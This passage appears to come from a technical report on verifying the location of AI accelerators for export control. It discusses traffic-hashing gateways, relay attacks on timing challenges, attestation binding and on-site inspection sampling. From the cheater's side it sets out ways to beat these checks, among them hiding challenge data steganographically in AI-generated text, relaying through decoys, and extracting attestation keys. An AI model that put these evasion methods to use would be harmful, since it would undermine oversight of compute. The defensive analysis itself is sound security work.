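A relay to another building has to send messages out of the site and receive messages back. A network tap, which copies or records the traffic on a cable, could show them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe such a system for a different purpose. They want to let the parties to an international agreement confirm that a data centre isn't secretly doing AI work it hasn't declared. Their design works as follows:

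1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's header that could hide information and releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. It calculates hashes of the messages' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes. The owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the work the owner declared.

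Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check the other side's equipment. The owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

If a performance challenge were relayed, the tap would record a message leaving the site soon after the challenge arrived and another entering before the answer left. The owner would have to explain both. These messages could be hard to find because the relay needs only about 400 bytes, while a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry 12.5 gigabytes during a 1-second challenge. Random samples would probably miss them, so the verifier should audit all the traffic from that second.

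The cheater might also hide the challenge in ordinary traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even after their checks, AI-generated text could hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A 32-byte random number is 256 bits, so hiding it would take about 2,560 tokens. At their assumed rate of 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, one GPU would take 1.3 seconds to send it, but 1,000 GPUs together would take 1.3 milliseconds. The answer would be easier to hide on its way back because the design does not limit hidden messages coming in.

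Cutting the outside links avoids the search. The gateway would block all traffic, deliver the challenge, and restore the connection only after it had received the answer. A decoy could not then reach any accelerator outside the building, however close. The deadline could also be much looser, because extra time would not help the decoy. This is the only case in which the verifier could disconnect a working data centre without visiting it, but the owner would have to accept a short outage for every check.

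The gateway's fixed schedule might help even without a cut. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to delay traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds. A relayed challenge would pass through the gateway twice, so even a nearby substitute could take 20 milliseconds longer to answer, the same delay that 2,000 kilometres of fibre would add. The verifier would have to put its clock inside the gateway to use this delay. The gateway would also have to hold every message for a minimum time, because a message that arrived just before a scheduled release might otherwise pass almost immediately. Cankaya and colleagues do not propose this use, and nobody appears to have tried it.

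All of this assumes that the gateway is the only way out of the site. Cankaya and colleagues require physical monitoring to ensure this, but leave the monitoring itself to others. It would have to be strict, since one unrecorded fibre or a small radio transmitter could carry a relay's 400 bytes. A tap at the boundary also can't detect a decoy exchanging messages with a substitute inside the building. Additional taps on the internal network might, and Cankaya and colleagues are designing them.

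Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway design still needs empirical testing and attempts by security specialists to defeat it. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical data-centre link. They note that other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at the higher speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

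### Tying several attestations to one machine

Another approach is to collect signed statements, called attestations, from several parts of a machine and check that they belong together. Each attestation describes the hardware and the software running on it. Without this check, a cheater might combine genuine attestations from different machines.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, address this problem for cloud computers. An Intel processor can attest which program it is running but not where it is, so they combine its attestation with one from the host's TPM. They call the method Data Center Execution Assurance. In outline:

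1. The TPM allows the use of a particular signing key only if its stored software hashes match an approved state.
2. The protected program on the Intel processor puts a hash of the matching public key into its own attestation.
3. The verifier checks both attestations, the link between them, and a certificate in which the cloud provider vouches for the TPM.

If the two attestations come from different machines, the hash of the public key does not match and the verifier rejects them. The verifier could not detect this from the software hashes alone, because two machines running the same software produce the same hashes. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's cloud and proved the method secure under their assumptions.

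The method assumes that the attacker may control all the software on the host but has no physical access to it, and that the cloud provider is honest about the hardware. These assumptions do not fit export control well, because in a check on AI chips the data centre's owner is under suspicion and can open the servers. The method also covers only the host's processor, so an accelerator would need an equivalent link of its own.

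*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method that does not use a TPM. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the processor's attestation. This adds about 5 milliseconds to the check. It also gives some protection against stolen keys, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its processor and an attacker therefore cannot use a key stolen from one machine to impersonate another.

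A decoy gets around this protection because it holds the registered chip's own key, so its identifier is the expected one and its certificate is valid. Sakurai excludes this case by assuming attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. For an export check, someone other than the owner would also have to issue the certificate, since an owner who had moved a chip would presumably still vouch for it.

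A related mistake is to check an attestation without confirming that it came through the same connection. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, sets up a connection with an exchange called a handshake. Some services include an attestation in the handshake to show customers that their data will go to a protected machine. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of linking the attestation to the connection and found that all of them allowed a relay in which the customer accepted an attestation from a different machine.

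The document is a draft by some of the people who found the flaw, and the internet standards body that hosts it has not endorsed it. However, several developers have acknowledged the problem, the main vulnerability has a public severity rating of 7.5 out of 10, and a security conference has accepted the underlying paper. Sardar (2026) adds in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that a thorough outside review of Meta's system missed the relay because the reviewers did not analyse the protocol mathematically.

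Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the attestation after the handshake and linking it to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. A random number chosen by the customer isn't enough, because it shows that the attestation is new but not that it came from the machine at the other end.

A verifier should follow this advice, but doing so would not expose a decoy, because the verifier's connection does end at the decoy. The decoy knows the shared secret and can use the registered chip's key to sign an attestation containing that secret. Linking more attestations makes a relay harder only if at least one of the keys is still secret. If the owner can extract one key from a server, the others in that server may also be at risk.

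Extracting a key may also cost less than the price of the hardware suggests. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks costing less than $1,000 on the memory connections of server processors, and say that researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from Intel machines. These results concern server processors, so they do not establish the cost for an AI accelerator. Another remedy would be to make the answer to the challenge depend on a secret that cannot leave the chip.

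### Inspecting the site

If an inspector disconnects a chip to run the challenge, for example after a late answer, they should cut the building's internal network as well as its outside links, because a substitute chip may be in the next room. A substitute in the same server would still pass, and a copied label could give it the right serial number. The inspector should therefore also compare the answering chip's fingerprint with the one the manufacturer recorded before the sale.

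The inspector doesn't have to test every chip. If the chips are chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one that is missing is approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number inspected)

If 50 of a site's 1,000 registered chips are missing, inspecting 59 gives about a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. If only one were missing, inspectors would have to check 950 for the same chance of discovering it. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect large-scale smuggling, but not to check on one particular chip.

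Visits should come at short notice, because a chip could return from Kaliningrad to Gdansk in less than a day, and an owner with a week's warning could also rent substitutes. Tamper-evident seals would make it harder to remove a chip unnoticed between visits. The inspector can also look for unrecorded cables and radio equipment, which a verifier using a network tap needs to rule out.

Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which already combines remote attestation with evidence collected on site. It keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its ways of confirming an entry include having members witness the machine in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai considers these measures costly and designed his own method to avoid them. The added cost seems easier to justify for a chip whose key may have been extracted.

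### Which relay each measure catches

The measures differ mainly in whether they depend on the answering accelerator's distance, its identity or its connection to the decoy. The table assumes the decoy holds the registered chip's key.

| Measure | Substitute in the same building | Substitute elsewhere in the city | Registered chip moved abroad | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | No | Rarely | Yes, if the delay exceeds the slack | Short, steady run time |
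| Simultaneous challenges | Only if there are too few substitutes | Only if there are too few substitutes | No, if every moved chip can answer | The verifier challenges all chips within reach |
| Fingerprint | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody can replay or simulate the response |
| Cutting outside links | No | Yes | Yes | No hidden link |
| Combined attestations | No | No | No | Would require keys that stay secret |
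| Inspection with a fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Short notice and enough chips inspected |

Cutting the outside links and checking a fingerprint would together guard against all three relays. Without the links, the decoy could not reach a chip abroad or across town, and the fingerprint check would reject a substitute chip in the building. The computation could take several seconds, because the check would no longer depend on detecting a small delay.

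If no reliable fingerprint is available, the verifier could cut the links and challenge every chip in the building at once. A pass would show that the building contained about as many working accelerators as the register listed, provided that none was fast enough to answer for two chips. The owner could still have replaced registered chips with others of the same class, but would have needed a spare, unregistered accelerator for each one removed.
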